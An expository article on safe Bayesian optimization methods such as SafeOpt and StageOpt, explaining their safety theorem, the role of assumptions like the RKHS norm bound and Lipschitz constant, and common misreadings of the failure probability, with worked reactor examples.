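# What safe Bayesian optimization guarantees certify, and how they are misread

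## What is safe Bayesian optimization, and what is it told before it starts?

Safe Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for finding good settings by experiment when a bad experiment can do damage. An engineer tuning a drone's controller, or a physician adjusting a spinal stimulator, learns how well a setting works only by trying it. Each trial takes time, the measurement is noisy, and some settings would crash the drone or hurt the patient. The methods choose trials one at a time, using a statistical model of the results so far to avoid settings whose safety value, a number that each trial yields, would fall below a threshold. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known of these methods. SafeOpt and its descendants start from settings that someone already takes to be safe, then try only settings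 that they have certified as safe using the model.

### Optimizing a function that nobody can write down

Black-box optimization means finding the input x that maximizes a quantity f(x) without a formula for f. The only way to learn about f(x) is to run an experiment at x, which gives y = f(x) + noise. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) calls such a problem expensive when time or resources limit it to between ten and a few thousand evaluations. Bayesian optimization suits these problems because it uses more computation to reduce the number of experiments. After each experiment, it refits a probabilistic model of f and uses that model to choose the next experiment.

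*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, gives a small example in which a cart must keep a pole upright while it jumps to new positions. The controller has four adjustable gains; the example fixes three and tunes the fourth between −10 and −2. Each trial is a 30-second run, scored by a cost that combines tracking error and control effort. After three random trials, the model predicts low cost near the lower end of the range, where it has no data yet, so the next trial tests a value there. By the tenth step, the model predicts the best value accurately, although the individual measurements vary considerably.

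The acquisition function is the rule that uses the model to choose the next input. One of the simplest, the upper confidence bound, picks the input where the predicted value plus a multiple of the model's uncertainty is highest. An input can be picked because its predicted value is high or because its uncertainty is high. Nothing in this rule prevents it from picking an input that would wreck the equipment.

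### Gaussian process regression

The model is almost always a Gaussian process. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 hardware studies and found only one that used something else. A Gaussian process treats the unknown function values as random variables, and the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. It is defined by a prior mean, which most users set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are assumed to be related. The widely used squared exponential kernel is largest when the two inputs coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. A parameter called the length scale controls how quickly it falls.

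After t trials, with the results collected in a vector yₜ, the model gives a posterior mean μₜ(x) and a posterior standard deviation σₜ(x) for every input x, whether or not anyone has tried it:

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here kₜ(x) lists the kernel values between x and the inputs tried so far, Kₜ is the matrix of kernel values among those inputs, λ is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of past results, with weights that depend on how the kernel relates x to the tried inputs. The posterior standard deviation starts at its prior value and shrinks as more inputs near x are tried.

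Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and a single trial returns the value 2. At an input whose kernel value with the tried input is 0.9, the posterior mean is 1.78 and the standard deviation is 0.44. At an input whose kernel value is only 0.1, the mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.995, so the trial gives almost no information about that input. The results yₜ do not appear in the second formula. As long as the kernel stays fixed, the model's uncertainty depends on where the trials took place and on the assumed kernel and noise, and a surprising result does not increase it.

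### Two ways to limit how wild a function can be

We can't infer anything about untried inputs from a finite number of trials unless the function is regular in some way. SafeOpt-type algorithms use two measures of regularity, and the user has to supply a number for each.

The first comes from the kernel. Every kernel has a space of functions that belongs to it, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. As Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out, one builds this space by placing kernel-shaped bumps at chosen inputs and adding them with weights, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and then including the limits of such sums. The space has a norm, which for a finite sum is

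‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

If a kernel has k = 0.9 between two inputs and k = 1 for each with itself, a function that equals 1 at both inputs can have a norm as low as 1.03, while a function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other has a norm of at least 4.47. The norm serves as a measure of roughness because large changes between inputs that are similar under the kernel make it large. It also grows with the size of the function, since doubling a function doubles its norm. The norm depends on the kernel too, so a function with a small norm under a short length scale may lie outside the space under a longer one. The RKHS norm bound B is an assumed upper limit on this norm for the unknown function.

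The second measure, the Lipschitz constant, has a more direct interpretation than the norm bound B. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between them: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′). Suppose a reactor's temperature can change by at most 3 degrees per turn of a valve, and one setting gives 80 degrees. Half a turn away, the temperature must be between 78.5 and 81.5 degrees. An engineer can sometimes justify such a limit from the physics of the machine.

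### The constraint holds during the search

Safe optimization adds a second unknown function, the safety function g, whose value each experiment also yields with noise, and a threshold h. The task is to

maximize f(x) subject to g(x) ≥ h, with g(xₜ) ≥ h at every query xₜ.

The last clause distinguishes this problem from others, because a single violation during the search counts as a failure even if the final answer is safe. A violation is a query at which the true safety function is below the threshold, regardless of the noisy reading.

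According to Stenger and colleagues, constrained Bayesian optimization allows violations during the search and requires only that the final solution respect the constraint, while safe optimization requires every sample to respect it. In a constrained problem, for example, an engineer might minimize the energy that a tracking controller uses. Without a limit on the tracking error, the best solution is to set every gain to zero and let the machine stand still, so the engineer adds a limit. A trial that exceeds it uses up one run, but the result helps the model estimate which gains satisfy the limit. For safe optimization, Stenger and colleagues give the example of a chemical reactor whose temperature must never pass a critical value.

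Kim and colleagues make the same distinction by consequence. Violating a feasibility constraint gives a useless solution but does no serious harm, while violating a safety constraint damages equipment or kills someone. Their general definition also includes a failure budget, the number of unsafe evaluations allowed before a run must stop. SafeOpt addresses the case where this budget is zero. Allowing no failures makes exploration slow and cautious, which is not always worthwhile. Fiedler and colleagues point out that if the robot survives its crashes and a crash only spoils a run, a method that tolerates a few crashes can explore less cautiously and end with a better controller.

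### One round of SafeOpt

With a zero budget, even the first experiment must be safe, but a model with a flat prior can't identify any input as safe before it has data. The user therefore supplies a safe seed, a starting set of experiments assumed to be safe. Each round then runs as follows, shown here for one objective f and one safety function g.

1. Build the confidence band. For every candidate x, the algorithm takes the interval from μₜ₋₁(x) − βₜσₜ₋₁(x) to μₜ₋₁(x) + βₜσₜ₋₁(x), once for f and once for g. The scaling factor βₜ is the number of posterior standard deviations by which the band extends to each side. The algorithm intersects the new interval with those of earlier rounds, so that the limits can only tighten. The band is meant to contain the function at all points and all times at once.
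2. Compute the safe set, the experiments that the algorithm currently certifies as safe. A candidate x′ enters if some point x already in the set has a lower limit for g high enough that even the steepest permitted descent from x to x′ stays above the threshold: lower limit at x − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. With a lower limit of 5, a threshold of 2 and L = 1.5, the point x vouches for everything within a distance of 2.
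3. Find the likely expanders. These are points in the safe set that would certify at least one new candidate if the measurement there came out at the upper limit of the band.
4. Find the likely maximizers. These are points in the safe set whose upper limit for f reaches at least the best lower limit for f, so that they could still turn out to be the optimum.
5. Query the expander or maximizer with the widest band.
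6. Record the noisy values of f and g, update both models, and begin again.

Early on, the widest bands tend to lie at the edge of the safe set, so the search mostly tries to expand the set. Later it alternates between expanding and refining. It can stop once no expander or maximizer has a band wider than a chosen tolerance, and then recommends the safe point with the highest lower limit for f.

If the best setting lies beyond a strip of unsafe ones, the search cannot reach it, because no chain of certified points leads there. The algorithm therefore aims only for the best point it can reach from the seed. Sui and colleagues note a variant of the second step that certifies a candidate when its own lower limit lies above h, without using L. This variant has become the popular form in robotics.

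One test in the SafeOpt paper shows the effect of the safe set. It replayed movie ratings from a public data set and counted a recommendation as unsafe if the user had rated the film below the threshold, which was the mean of all ratings. For one user, the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5. SafeOpt's next four picks, including *The Empire Strikes Back* and *Stargate*, all scored above the threshold. The plain upper-confidence-bound rule explored further from the seed, and its fourth pick, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below the threshold. Over many users and 300 rounds each, SafeOpt still made unsafe recommendations, but very rarely.

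### From one function to several

In the 2015 algorithm, f and g were the same function, so safety meant a minimum level of performance. In one data set, the algorithm maximized film ratings while trying to keep them above a threshold. In a second, it did the same with muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries.

In robotics, a controller with high gains can follow its path closely on average and still overshoot and exceed the limits on its inputs, so a good performance score does not imply a safe run. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) separates safety from performance. Its version of SafeOpt, called SafeOpt-MC, accepts any number of safety functions beside the objective, each with its own model, and a candidate enters the safe set only if it passes for all of them. SafeOpt-MC also accepts context variables, such as a quadrotor's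 flying speed, so that data from slow flight can inform which settings are safe at higher speed.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduced StageOpt. This algorithm certifies points the same way SafeOpt does, but it first uses its queries to enlarge the safe set and only then looks for the optimum inside it. This order helps when safety and usefulness have different scales or need different measurements. In a clinical trial, the first stage can consist only of asking the patient about comfort.

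Later variants mostly relax practical limits. Fiedler and colleagues list a swarm-based search for continuous inputs, a version that uses random projections and has tuned a particle accelerator, and one that can switch to a backup controller. They add their own variant, which certifies points using L and a bound on the noise, without B.

Safe Bayesian optimization has a modest but established place in engineering. Of the 110 hardware studies reviewed by Stenger and colleagues, 57 used plain Bayesian optimization and 16 used safe exploration, one of the most common extensions. Another 10 had constraints that the search could violate. Much of this work took place on laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and small drones, and the reviewers observe that the methods are more advanced than what engineers use outside the laboratory.

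### What a person supplies beforehand

A SafeOpt-type algorithm begins with a good deal of information that no experiment in the run has produced.

| Input | What the person states | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | The finite list of experiments the search may consider | Everywhere |
| Objective f | What counts as a good result | Maximizers, final recommendation |
| Safety function g | Which measured quantity must stay high enough | Safe set, expanders |
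| Threshold h | The value of g below which an experiment counts as unsafe | Safe set, expanders |
| Safe seed | Experiments that satisfy g(x) ≥ h before any data | First round |
| Kernel | How strongly results at two inputs are related, including the length scale | Posterior mean and standard deviation |
| RKHS norm bound B | How rough the function can be, measured by that kernel | Scaling factor |
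| Lipschitz constant L | How fast the function can change per unit of distance | Safe set, expanders |
| Noise level | How far a reading can stray from the true value | Model and scaling factor |
| Failure probability δ | The allowed chance, over the noise in one whole run, that the band fails | Scaling factor |

Three of the inputs meet in the scaling factor. The formula in the StageOpt paper, which Fiedler and colleagues trace to the bound most common in analyses of SafeOpt-type algorithms, is

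βₜ = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R expresses the noise level and γ is the most information that t − 1 well-chosen measurements could give about the function, a quantity that follows from the kernel, the list of candidates and the noise. The inputs pull on the band with unequal force. With B = 5, R = 1 and γ = 10, a δ of 0.05 gives a scaling factor of 10.3. Cutting δ fiftyfold, to 0.001, raises it only to 11.0. Doubling B raises it to 15.3. A user can ask for a much smaller failure probability at little cost, then, while a mistake about roughness passes straight into the width of the band on which every safety decision rests.

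The table lists both claims about the world and decisions. The seed, B, L and the noise level are claims that can be false, and whether a user can know them is a hard question. The threshold and the failure probability are decisions about how much risk to accept. The safety function is also a decision, and it has to be chosen first because h, B and L have no meaning until someone has said which quantity they describe.

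The mathematics leaves that decision almost entirely open. Berkenkamp and colleagues allow a safety constraint to represent any quantity, whether it depends on the robot's states, its inputs or its surroundings. To keep a robot off an obstacle, they suggest, g can return the smallest distance to the obstacle along the path. The six steps would run the same way if g returned the number of degrees by which the motor stays below its temperature limit, but they would then certify settings that keep the motor cool, without taking the obstacle into account. The loop's data can change the estimate of g and the edge of the safe set, but no step adds or replaces a safety function. Robotics researchers stopped treating performance as safety because they knew how high-gain controllers behave, and they wrote the new constraints in by hand.

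## What exactly does the safety theorem promise?

Once someone has chosen the safety functions and supplied the other inputs, a SafeOpt-type algorithm comes with a theorem that covers every query of a run. Sui and colleagues give a convenient version as Theorem 1 of the StageOpt paper, where they allow any number of safety functions g₁, …, gₙ, each with its own threshold hᵢ. The conditions are:

- The candidates form a finite list, and each gᵢ is one fixed function on that list.
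- Each gᵢ has an RKHS norm of at most B, measured with the kernel that the model uses.
- Each gᵢ has Lipschitz constant Lᵢ.
- The safe seed is not empty, and gᵢ(x) ≥ hᵢ for every x in it and every i.
- The noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter R. Given everything that has happened so far, the next noise term η satisfies E[exp(sη)] ≤ exp(s²R²/2) for every number s. It therefore averages zero, and its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R.
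- The algorithm uses the scaling factor βₜ = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Under these conditions, two claims hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Safety: gᵢ(xₜ) ≥ hᵢ for every round t ≥ 1 and every i.
- Exploration: from some round t* onwards, the safe set includes every candidate that the algorithm could reach from the seed if it knew the safety functions to within a chosen accuracy ε.

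The original 2015 theorem has the same structure, with a single function f as both objective and safety function. Instead of the exploration claim, Sui and colleagues proved that from round t* onwards the recommended point is within ε of the best value reachable from the seed. They required bounded noise, which excludes Gaussian noise. Their scaling factor was √(2B + 300γₜ ln³(t/δ)), where B is an upper bound on the squared norm of f. For a function of norm 2 (B = 4), with γₜ = 5 and δ = 0.01, the factor is about 1,083 at round 100. If the kernel has k(x, x) = 1, such a function stays between −2 and 2, so a band scaled by this factor certifies almost nothing until the posterior standard deviation falls below about 0.002.

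Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) derived the newer factor in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* for optimization without a safety constraint. With the same numbers and R = 0.1, it is 2.46. In the StageOpt paper, Sui and colleagues use this factor but keep the older theorem's norm condition, ‖gᵢ‖² ≤ B, although the formula needs ‖gᵢ‖ ≤ B. This is harmless if B is at least 1, because the first condition then implies the second. For smaller B, the band would be too narrow.

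Fiedler and colleagues note that the formula also requires λ, the noise variance entered into the regression, to be greater than 1, or at least 1 if the kernel is strictly positive definite. This condition is easy to miss. The actual noise can be much smaller. As Chowdhury and Gopalan explain, the Gaussian process and its normal noise only help to design the algorithm, and the proof doesn't assume that either describes the real system. For a smaller λ, a related formula divides R by √λ, so a user who enters λ = 0.01 with R = 0.1 has to multiply the square root by 1 instead of 0.1.

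### From the confidence band to the safe set

The proof of the safety claim has two parts. The first shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the band contains the safety function everywhere and in every round:

|g(x) − μₜ₋₁(x)| ≤ βₜ σₜ₋₁(x) for all x and all t ≥ 1.

Each reading is g(xₛ) + ηₛ, a true value plus noise. If wₛ(x) is its weight in the posterior mean, the error of the model at x is

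g(x) − μ(x) = [g(x) − Σₛ wₛ(x) g(xₛ)] − Σₛ wₛ(x) ηₛ.

The bracket is the error that would remain if every reading were perfect. It arises because the algorithm has not tried every input and because the regression pulls its estimates towards zero. For a function of norm 1, this error is at most σ(x). The error grows in proportion to the function, so for norm B it is at most B · σ(x), which gives the B in the scaling factor.

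The other term is the accumulated noise. The usual formula for the variance of a weighted sum does not apply, because the algorithm chose each input based on earlier readings, which makes the weights depend on the noise. Chowdhury and Gopalan prove an inequality that holds despite this dependence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accumulated noise, measured on a scale that adjusts to the inputs tried so far, stays within a limit in all rounds at once. The noise then contributes at most R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))) times σ(x) at x. The inequality does not involve x, so a single δ can cover every candidate.

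The information gained from readings at a set of inputs is ½ ln det(I + K/λ), and γₜ is the largest value that any t inputs could give. With k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 1, one reading gives 0.35 and ninety-nine readings at the same input give 2.3. Repeated readings add less and less, and for the squared exponential kernel γₜ grows only like a power of ln t. The scaling factor therefore rises slowly during a run.

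The second part of the proof is an induction over rounds. Suppose that the band holds, and let ℓₜ(z) be the lower limit for g at z. If the algorithm admits a candidate x in round t because some z already in the safe set vouches for it, then

h ≤ ℓₜ(z) − L · d(z, x) ≤ g(z) − L · d(z, x) ≤ g(x).

The first inequality is the admission rule. The second holds because the lower limit lies below the true value, and the third is the Lipschitz condition. Every admitted candidate is therefore safe, and so is every query, since the algorithm queries only members of the safe set. These conclusions are certain if the band holds, so the induction adds no further probability of failure. It also proves slightly more than the theorem states, because members of the safe set that the algorithm never queries are safe too. StageOpt's second stage stays safe for the same reason.

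The proof uses the seed to set the starting values. The algorithm gives each seed point a lower limit of h before any data arrive, and that limit can never fall. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that this keeps the seed in the safe set whatever is observed later. If a seed point is unsafe, its lower limit is wrong from the start, and no observation can remove the point from the set.

The safety proof is even shorter for the variant without a Lipschitz constant. If the variant admits x and the band holds, then h ≤ ℓₜ(x) ≤ g(x). Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that this variant is safe with the same probability, but they find it difficult to prove that it explores everything it can reach.

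### A reactor in scaled units

Suppose an engineer tunes the feed rate of a chemical reactor. The safety function g is the temperature margin, which is how far the temperature is below its upper limit, in units of 10 degrees, so g = 1.2 means 12 degrees below the limit. The safety threshold h is 0. The kernel has k(x, x) = 1, the model uses λ = 1, and the thermometer's error has R = 0.1, or 1 degree. The margin changes by at most L = 2 per unit of feed rate.

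With γ = 5 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √(2(5 + 1 + 4.605)) = 4.61, and multiplying by R gives 0.46. The scaling factor is therefore 2.46 if B = 2 and 10.46 if B = 10. At one feed rate, the posterior mean is 1.2 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.1. Dividing the lower limit by L gives the certified radius, which is the distance from this feed rate within which other feed rates are certified safe.

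| | B = 2 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling factor β | 2.46 | 10.46 |
| Confidence band for g | 0.95 to 1.45 | 0.15 to 2.25 |
| Certified radius | 0.48 | 0.08 |

Both columns use the same data, so the assumed roughness alone makes the certified radius six times smaller. More data can compensate, but slowly. With λ = 1, n readings at a single feed rate reduce the standard deviation there to 1/√(n + 1), so a standard deviation of 0.1 already requires ninety-nine readings, or the equivalent from neighbouring feed rates. To certify a radius of 0.48 with B = 10, the engineer would need about 1,800 readings, even if γ stayed at 5.

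If the reactor also makes a toxic by-product that nobody measures, every number in the table stays the same.

### Several constraints and one failure probability

A real reactor might also have limits on pressure and flow. The StageOpt theorem gives a single failure probability, δ, for all n constraints together, but the lemma behind it covers one function at a time and allows each a failure probability of δ. Sui and colleagues do not show how these probabilities combine. If each of three confidence bands can fail with probability 0.01, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 0.03.

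Computing each band with δ/n in place of δ fixes this. The failure probabilities then add up to at most δ, whether or not the errors of the different sensors are related. For the reactor with three constraints and B = 2, this raises the scaling factor only from 2.46 to 2.48. The shares don't have to be equal. An engineer who fears a pressure failure most can assign 0.001 to pressure and divide the remaining 0.009 between the other two constraints. Without such a split, a single δ limits only the chance that something fails, and all of that chance may fall on the most dangerous constraint.

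Berkenkamp and colleagues handle the problem differently in SafeOpt-MC. They combine the objective and all the safety functions into one function with an extra input, an index that selects which of them to return. A single band for the combined function then covers all of its parts with one δ. Its scaling factor is

B + 4R √(γ₍ₜ₋₁₎ₘ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where m is the number of functions, including the objective. The index on γ is (t − 1)m because each experiment now yields m readings.

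In this formula, B is an upper bound on the norm of the combined function. If the model treats the functions as unrelated, their squared norms add, so an objective and two constraints of norm 2 each have a combined norm of √12, or about 3.46. A user who enters 2 because each function has norm 2 gets a band narrower than the theorem requires. The analysis also does not cover noise that is correlated between functions, which can occur when the same disturbance affects several sensors.

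### What the failure probability counts

The probability in the theorem is over the noise. Fiedler and colleagues emphasize that the safety function is fixed, though unknown, and that only the data are random. If the engineer repeated the whole run many times on the same reactor with fresh noise, the band would fail in at most about 1 repetition in 100. The same limit applies to every function that meets the conditions. Berkenkamp and colleagues remark that even an adversary could choose the function, as long as its norm stays within the bound.

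The guarantee changes if the function, like the noise, is random. *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) assumes that the payoff and constraint functions are both drawn from Gaussian processes. The failure probability is then an average over functions as well as noise, so it can be small even if the algorithm fails often on a few unusual functions. An engineer has only one reactor, and its functions may be among the unusual ones.

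Because the safety function is fixed, δ limits how often the whole procedure goes wrong. It does not give the probability that a particular setting is safe once the data are in. Suppose the algorithm has certified a feed rate of 3.2 by round 40. The margin at 3.2 is either above zero or below it, and the theorem assigns no probability to the two cases. To get a probability for this feed rate, the engineer would have to say how likely different safety functions were before the run, which the theorem does not require.

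The failure probability covers the whole run, however long it lasts. Other methods limit the failure probability at each step, which is a weaker guarantee for the same number. Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with a constrained method of this kind. To get a failure probability of 0.1 for the whole run, they divided 0.1 by the number of rounds. With 100 rounds, that left 0.001 for each, and the constrained method explored so cautiously that it missed the optimum. A SafeOpt-type algorithm covers the whole run because βₜ grows. If a user holds the scaling factor constant, as Berkenkamp and colleagues do in their drone experiments with a value of 2, the guarantee roughly becomes a limit on the failure probability per iteration.

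The chance of a failure grows with the number of runs. If a company tunes a hundred reactors, and each run independently fails with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep that chance below 1% across all hundred runs, each run needs δ = 0.0001, which raises the scaling factor in the reactor example from 2.46 to 2.55. This small correction is enough only if the theorem's conditions hold in every run. If all the runs use the same wrong B, their failures are no longer independent, and lowering δ helps little.

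When the conditions hold, the true rate of violations can be well below δ, because the band can fail without a violation. For instance, g may lie above the upper limit, or the error may occur at a candidate that the algorithm never tries.

The theorem does not limit how bad a failure can be. Suppose the band fails at one feed rate, where the lower limit is 0.95 and the true margin is 0.3. The algorithm then certifies every feed rate within 0.48 of it, although the true margin could reach zero at a distance of 0.15 and fall to about −0.65 at the edge of the certified range. Because the limits only tighten, later readings do not withdraw the certification, so one failure of the band can lead to many violations.

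The theorem's conditions limit how low g can go, because with k(x, x) = 1 a function of norm B never falls below −B. For B = 2 that is 20 degrees above the temperature limit, and for B = 10 it is 100 degrees. Under the theorem, a run that exceeds the limit by a tenth of a degree and a run that exceeds it by 20 degrees both count simply as violations. δ does not depend on whether a violation would spoil a batch or burst a vessel, so whoever chooses δ has to consider the possible damage.

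### The best setting within reach

The exploration claim concerns a set that depends on the seed. Sui and colleagues define it in the 2015 paper by asking what an algorithm could certify if it knew the function only to within ε. In the version for several constraints, one step enlarges a safe set S to

R(S) = S ∪ {x : for every i, some x′ in S has gᵢ(x′) − ε − Lᵢ · d(x′, x) ≥ hᵢ}.

The reachable set is the result of starting from the seed and repeating this step until no new settings enter. The 2015 theorem compares the recommended setting with the best one in this set, so a better setting outside it doesn't count against the algorithm, even if that setting is safe.

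A strip of safe settings with a small margin can stop the search, just as an unsafe strip can. Suppose the reactor's candidate feed rates lie 0.1 apart, with L = 2 and ε = 0.1. The algorithm can use one feed rate to certify the next only if the first has a margin of at least 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3, or 3 degrees. If every feed rate in some stretch has a margin of 2 degrees, all are safe, but the search stops at the first one. A cautious engineer who enters L = 5 raises the required margin to 6 degrees. Overstating L protects the safety claim, but it reduces the range of settings the algorithm can reach.

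The theorem also limits how long the exploration takes. In the StageOpt version, t* is the first round for which

t* / (β² γ) ≥ C (N + 1) / ε²,

where N is the number of candidates reachable with perfect knowledge, β and γ take their values for that round, and C = 8/ln(1 + 1/λ). With λ = 1, C is about 11.5. For fifty reachable feed rates and ε = 0.1, and with β and γ held at 2.46 and 5, t* is about 1.8 million experiments. The bound covers the worst case, and nobody plans a run around it. In their simulations with 625 candidates, Sui and colleagues gave the expansion stage at most 80 rounds. The safety claim does not depend on t* and applies from the first query, so a run that stops early keeps it and loses only the assurance that the search was complete.

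A separate theorem for StageOpt's second stage guarantees that the algorithm finds a point whose objective value is within a tolerance ζ of the best in the region that the first stage established. This guarantee has its own probability of at least 1 − δ because it relies on a confidence band for the objective. Safety, full exploration and a near-optimal result therefore hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

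### The average outcome and the actual one

The safety claim concerns g(xₜ), the value without noise. How much that covers depends on where the noise comes from.

In the reactor example, the noise was thermometer error. The reading is off by a degree or so, but g(x) is the reactor's actual margin at feed rate x, so a claim about g is a claim about the reactor. Noise can also come from the process itself. Feedstock varies from batch to batch and the room is warmer on some days, so the same feed rate produces different temperatures. In that case, g(x) is the average margin at feed rate x, and the margin in any one batch is g(x) plus that batch's deviation.

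Suppose these deviations are normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, or 2 degrees, and the average margin at some feed rate is 0.1. The feed rate satisfies g(x) ≥ 0, so the algorithm would be correct to certify it. But a batch exceeds the temperature limit whenever its deviation is below −0.1, half a standard deviation under the mean, which happens in about 31% of batches. None of these batches counts as a violation. More data would not help, because it would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not reduce the variation between batches.

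The noise in published applications is often of this kind. Berkenkamp and colleagues' noise term includes random disturbances and any randomness in the algorithm and the initial conditions. When they tuned a drone's linear controller, the state measurements were accurate, and the noise setting mostly accounted for differences in where the drone started. A drone that starts from a worse position actually flies a worse path. In the 2015 paper, Sui and colleagues describe f as an expected reward. If f is a patient's expected comfort under a stimulation pattern, and comfort varies from day to day, a pattern can satisfy the constraint and still hurt on some days.

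An engineer who cares about individual batches can raise the threshold. If batches deviate normally from the average with a standard deviation of 0.2, requiring an average margin of 0.47 instead of 0 keeps each batch below the temperature limit with 99% probability. Keeping all of a hundred batches below it with about the same probability requires an average margin of at least 0.74. The higher threshold shrinks the safe set, and the seed has to meet it too. R must also be at least 0.2, which raises the scaling factor for B = 2 to 2.92.

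This correction requires knowing the far tail of the deviations' distribution, which the original theorem did not. It also assumes the same standard deviation for every feed rate. The safety function describes only the average, so the algorithm treats a steady feed rate and an erratic one as equally safe if their averages are equal. If the spread differs between feed rates, the engineer can set the threshold for the most erratic one, or define a new safety function that accounts for the spread and find a way to measure it in each experiment.

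## Can a user know that the theorem's conditions hold?

The safety theorem offers no way to check its conditions, so an engineer has to justify each one from other evidence. Most of that evidence has to exist before the first experiment, because an experiment that might expose a wrong assumption could itself be unsafe. Engineers often have good evidence for the safe seed but usually have none for the norm bound B.

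### The seed, the noise and the slope

A reactor that has run at one feed rate for two years has a record of its temperature at that rate. If single readings have a noise parameter of 0.1, which is 1 degree in the reactor example, the average of 25 independent readings has a standard error of at most 0.2 degrees. That is precise enough to show whether the average margin at this feed rate is above zero. But the theorem assumes that the safety function stays fixed, and an ageing catalyst or a fouled heat exchanger changes it. A feed rate that was safe last year may therefore be an unsafe seed today.

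Repeated readings at the seed also give an estimate of the noise parameter R. Fiedler and colleagues consider the sub-Gaussian noise condition clear and in many cases harmless, but repeated readings can miss problems. If one reading in a thousand is a wild outlier, a hundred repetitions have a 90% chance of containing none. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) mention network delays and radar measurements as sources of noise that breaks the usual condition. They also point out that the noise in parameter tuning often depends strongly on the parameters, and repetitions at the seed measure only the noise there. Repetitions also can't reveal a constant error. A thermometer that always reads 2 degrees low gives consistent readings and overstates the margin by 2 degrees at every feed rate, so the engineer needs a second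 instrument to find the error.

The Lipschitz constant L is harder to establish, but an engineer can at least reason about it in the machine's physical units. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2024) suggests deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Estimating it from experiments on the real machine is circular, because those experiments already have to be safe.

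The slope near the seed may also differ greatly from the slope elsewhere. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by a constant at every step. Over 100,000 steps, a constant of 0.9999 reduces an initial distance of 1 to about 0.00005, while a constant of 1.0001 increases it to about 22,000. A safety function based on this distance is almost flat on the stable side and extremely steep just beyond it. An engineer who estimates L from stable runs would get a value that is far too small at the stability boundary, where the algorithm relies on it.

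### Does the function belong to the kernel's space?

The bound B makes sense only if the safety function belongs to the kernel's function space. Tokmak and colleagues consider this condition generally unrestrictive, because for many kernels the space contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function. Fiedler and colleagues accept this result but regard membership as a much stricter condition than approximation. A function can be arbitrarily close to members of the space without being a member, and a space with the wrong length scale may exclude it. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) call the space of the squared exponential kernel rather small and see this as a practical problem.

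Because the theorem assumes a finite list of candidates, this question becomes whether B is large enough to bound the function's norm. If the kernel is strictly positive definite, every function on a finite list belongs to the space restricted to that list. The function's norm there is √(gᵀK⁻¹g), where the vector g contains the function's values and K is the matrix of kernel values. This norm can be very large.

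A longer length scale can make the norm much larger. For the function that equals 1 at one input and −1 at another, doubling the length scale of a squared exponential kernel raises the kernel value from 0.9 to 0.974 and the norm from 4.47 to 8.8. Quadrupling the original length scale raises the norm to 17.5. A bound of B = 5 is valid for the first kernel but too small for the other two, so a user can't choose B without fixing the length scale.

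Many users let the software refit the length scale during the run. Fiedler and colleagues note that theoretical guarantees for this practice are only slowly emerging. The refitted value also depends on data from the safe set, and the function may be much rougher outside it.

### Why engineering knowledge does not give a value for B

An engineer may know the range of a temperature and how quickly it can change, but neither fact gives an upper bound on the RKHS norm.

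For a kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs, the squared norm is a weighted integral over the frequencies present in the function, with higher weights on frequencies that are less plausible under the kernel. For the squared exponential kernel with length scale ℓ, the weight grows in proportion to exp(ℓ²ω²/2), where ω is the angular frequency. A ripple that completes one cycle per length scale has ω = 2π/ℓ, so its weight is about 370 million times that of a very slow variation. The norm is the square root of this integral, so a ripple of amplitude 0.001 contributes roughly as much to it as a slow variation of amplitude 19.

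No thermometer with an error of 0.1 would detect such a ripple, and its slope is at most about 0.006 per length scale. The ripple itself is harmless because it changes the temperature margin by only a hundredth of a degree. But two functions that look identical to the engineer can have norms of 2 and 19. To bound the norm, the engineer would need to know how fast the function's frequency content decays, including at frequencies where it is too small to measure.

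Fiedler and colleagues reviewed other ways of expressing the norm, such as weighted sums and optimization problems over finite sets of inputs. These formulas are useful in theory, but they found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a numerical upper bound in a non-trivial case. As of May 2026, Wenzel and colleagues still held that reasonable prior knowledge does not in general yield such a bound.

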